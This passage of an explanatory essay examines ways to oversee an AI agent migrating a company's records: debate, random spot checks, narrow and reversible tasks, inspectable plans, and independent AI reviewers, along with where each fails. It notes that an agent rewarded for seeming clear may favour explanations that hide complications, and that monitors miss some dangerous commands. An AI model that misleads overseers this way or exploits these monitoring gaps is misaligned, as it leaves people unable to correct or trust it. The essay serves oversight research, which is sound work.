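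Using AI judges in place of people gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. When several similar AI judges discussed a question, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. In groups of different models, the opposite was true.

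According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier experiments, debate worked well when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. When they had no such text, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. The storage agent's case looks more like the first situation, because the agent knows many facts about the files that the manager doesn't.

Debate may also become less effective as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study that tested oversight in four games. At a given gap, debate succeeded more often than the other methods, but every method did worse as the overseen system grew stronger.

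The manager can check some claims without judging an argument. If the agent says every record survived the move, she can open some records at random. If 5% of all the records are damaged, she has only about a 5% chance of finding no damage in 59 checks.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies this kind of checking, in which a person verifies a claim without seeing how the system reached it. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out incorrectly. If the manager overlooks one damaged record in five, she needs 74 checks for the same assurance. The guarantees must also hold whatever the system has said so far, because its answers can influence what the person checks next. So the manager, not the agent, should choose which records to open. Even then, a random sample will probably miss a single lost file, such as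 the report under a legal hold.

### Giving the machine less to do at once

One way to avoid these difficulties is not to give a machine such large plans. Arbital describes a "task AGI", which carries out orders of limited scope that it can finish with limited effort. If it is told to paint one car pink, it paints one car and stops. It should also avoid unnecessary side effects and tell people about any large effects it expects. Designers would have to define "side effect" carefully, because a machine that tried as hard as possible to minimise its impact might rearrange everything else to do so.

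Narrow tasks mainly help the agent find the right questions, because a short plan contains fewer choices and a limited search turns up fewer harmful plans that look attractive. When work is split into several tasks, the benefit comes from what people learn between them. If the auditors complain after the first task, the manager can ask about access before approving the second. Splitting the work isn't enough without this learning. If the storage agent divides its ten important choices into five tasks of two, it flags both choices in a given task 81% of the time, but it still has only a 35% chance of flagging all ten.

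Christiano objects that this would require a person to take part in every medium-term or long-term decision, which would soon take an impractical amount of effort. To answer the system's questions, she may also need advice from other AI systems, which will have questions of their own. If each question led to two more, one question would lead to 32 in the fifth round of advice. He suggests that a system could consult a person only occasionally and otherwise act on its prediction of what she would say. This would save her time, but the system would mostly be acting on a best guess.

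Small, reversible steps let the manager judge a result instead of a prediction. The agent could move one department's records, keep the old copies for three months, and let people work with the new system. If the accounts won't open, those people can tell her, even if she doesn't understand the plan or trust the agent's description of it. The company has to pay for two sets of storage during that time, and the move takes longer. The method also doesn't work for steps that nobody can reverse, such as sending confidential files to a supplier.

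Some harms come from a combination of steps that each look reasonable, so someone still has to look at the plan as a whole. The agent might transfer the encryption keys to the new supplier, cancel the old contract and later erase the old copies. Together, these steps would leave the company unable to read its own records if the new supplier failed.

People can check steps most easily when each one has a clear right answer. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that the evidence for supervising each step comes mainly from mathematics and programming, and that open-ended work by agents often lacks clear right answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that splitting up a difficult question can leave smaller questions on which experts still disagree, but that the split is worthwhile as long as people can judge each part better than the whole.

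### Preferring plans that people can follow

A designer could also have the agent choose an inspectable plan, one whose important consequences the manager can understand well enough to approve or reject. If the agent moves the records with a standard tool, one folder at a time, she can follow what it is doing and judge its description of the work, and her technical staff can check that description against the logs.

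The drawback is that she may not be able to understand the best plan. If the best inspectable plan cuts storage costs by 40% and the best plan of any kind cuts them by 50%, she gives up ten percentage points of savings to be able to check the plan. Many offices would accept that. The choice is harder for a company whose competitors accept plans that nobody understands. Christiano and colleagues worry that such plans may turn out to be very effective, which would give some developers a strong incentive to use them despite the risk. They want a reporter that people can trust so that nobody has to make this trade.

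The agent also needs a reliable way to test whether she has understood. If it earns a higher score when she says a plan is clear, it will favour plans and explanations that seem clear to her, including ones that leave out an awkward complication. Arbital lists as an open problem how to get a machine to explain things to people without making it search for the explanation they rate most highly. One safer test would be to have her predict what the plan will do in a few cases and compare her predictions with the results.

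### Having other machines review the plan

An independent AI reviewer can read all 40,000 steps. It might flag a choice that the agent missed, and it can explain a technical risk to someone who wouldn't have recognised it. *LLM Wardens* (2026) describes such a reviewer for conversations with a persuasive AI. After each turn, the "warden" either sends the user private advice or stays silent. It can't block the other system's messages, so the user still makes the decision.

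A reviewer that sees only the storage agent's summary can be misled as easily as the manager. The reviewer needs access to the files, the logs and, if possible, the agent's reasoning, which is one reason the decline in Astra's monitorability matters.

Several reviewers are better than one if they make different mistakes. A 2025 essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog recommends using many largely independent safeguards. In Anthropic's test of auto mode, the automatic check missed 11% of dangerous commands. Three reviewers that each missed 11% independently would all miss the same command only about 0.13% of the time. But if five of those 11 percentage points came from a kind of danger that none of them recognised, the three together would still miss about 5%, and adding more reviewers of the same kind would barely help.

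Reviewing everything also takes computing power that could have gone into the work. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, and says this requires significant computation. Companies have been slower to adopt methods, such as debate, that are designed for systems more capable than their overseers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says there is no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production, and reports finding no research on how people could oversee very large volumes of AI output.
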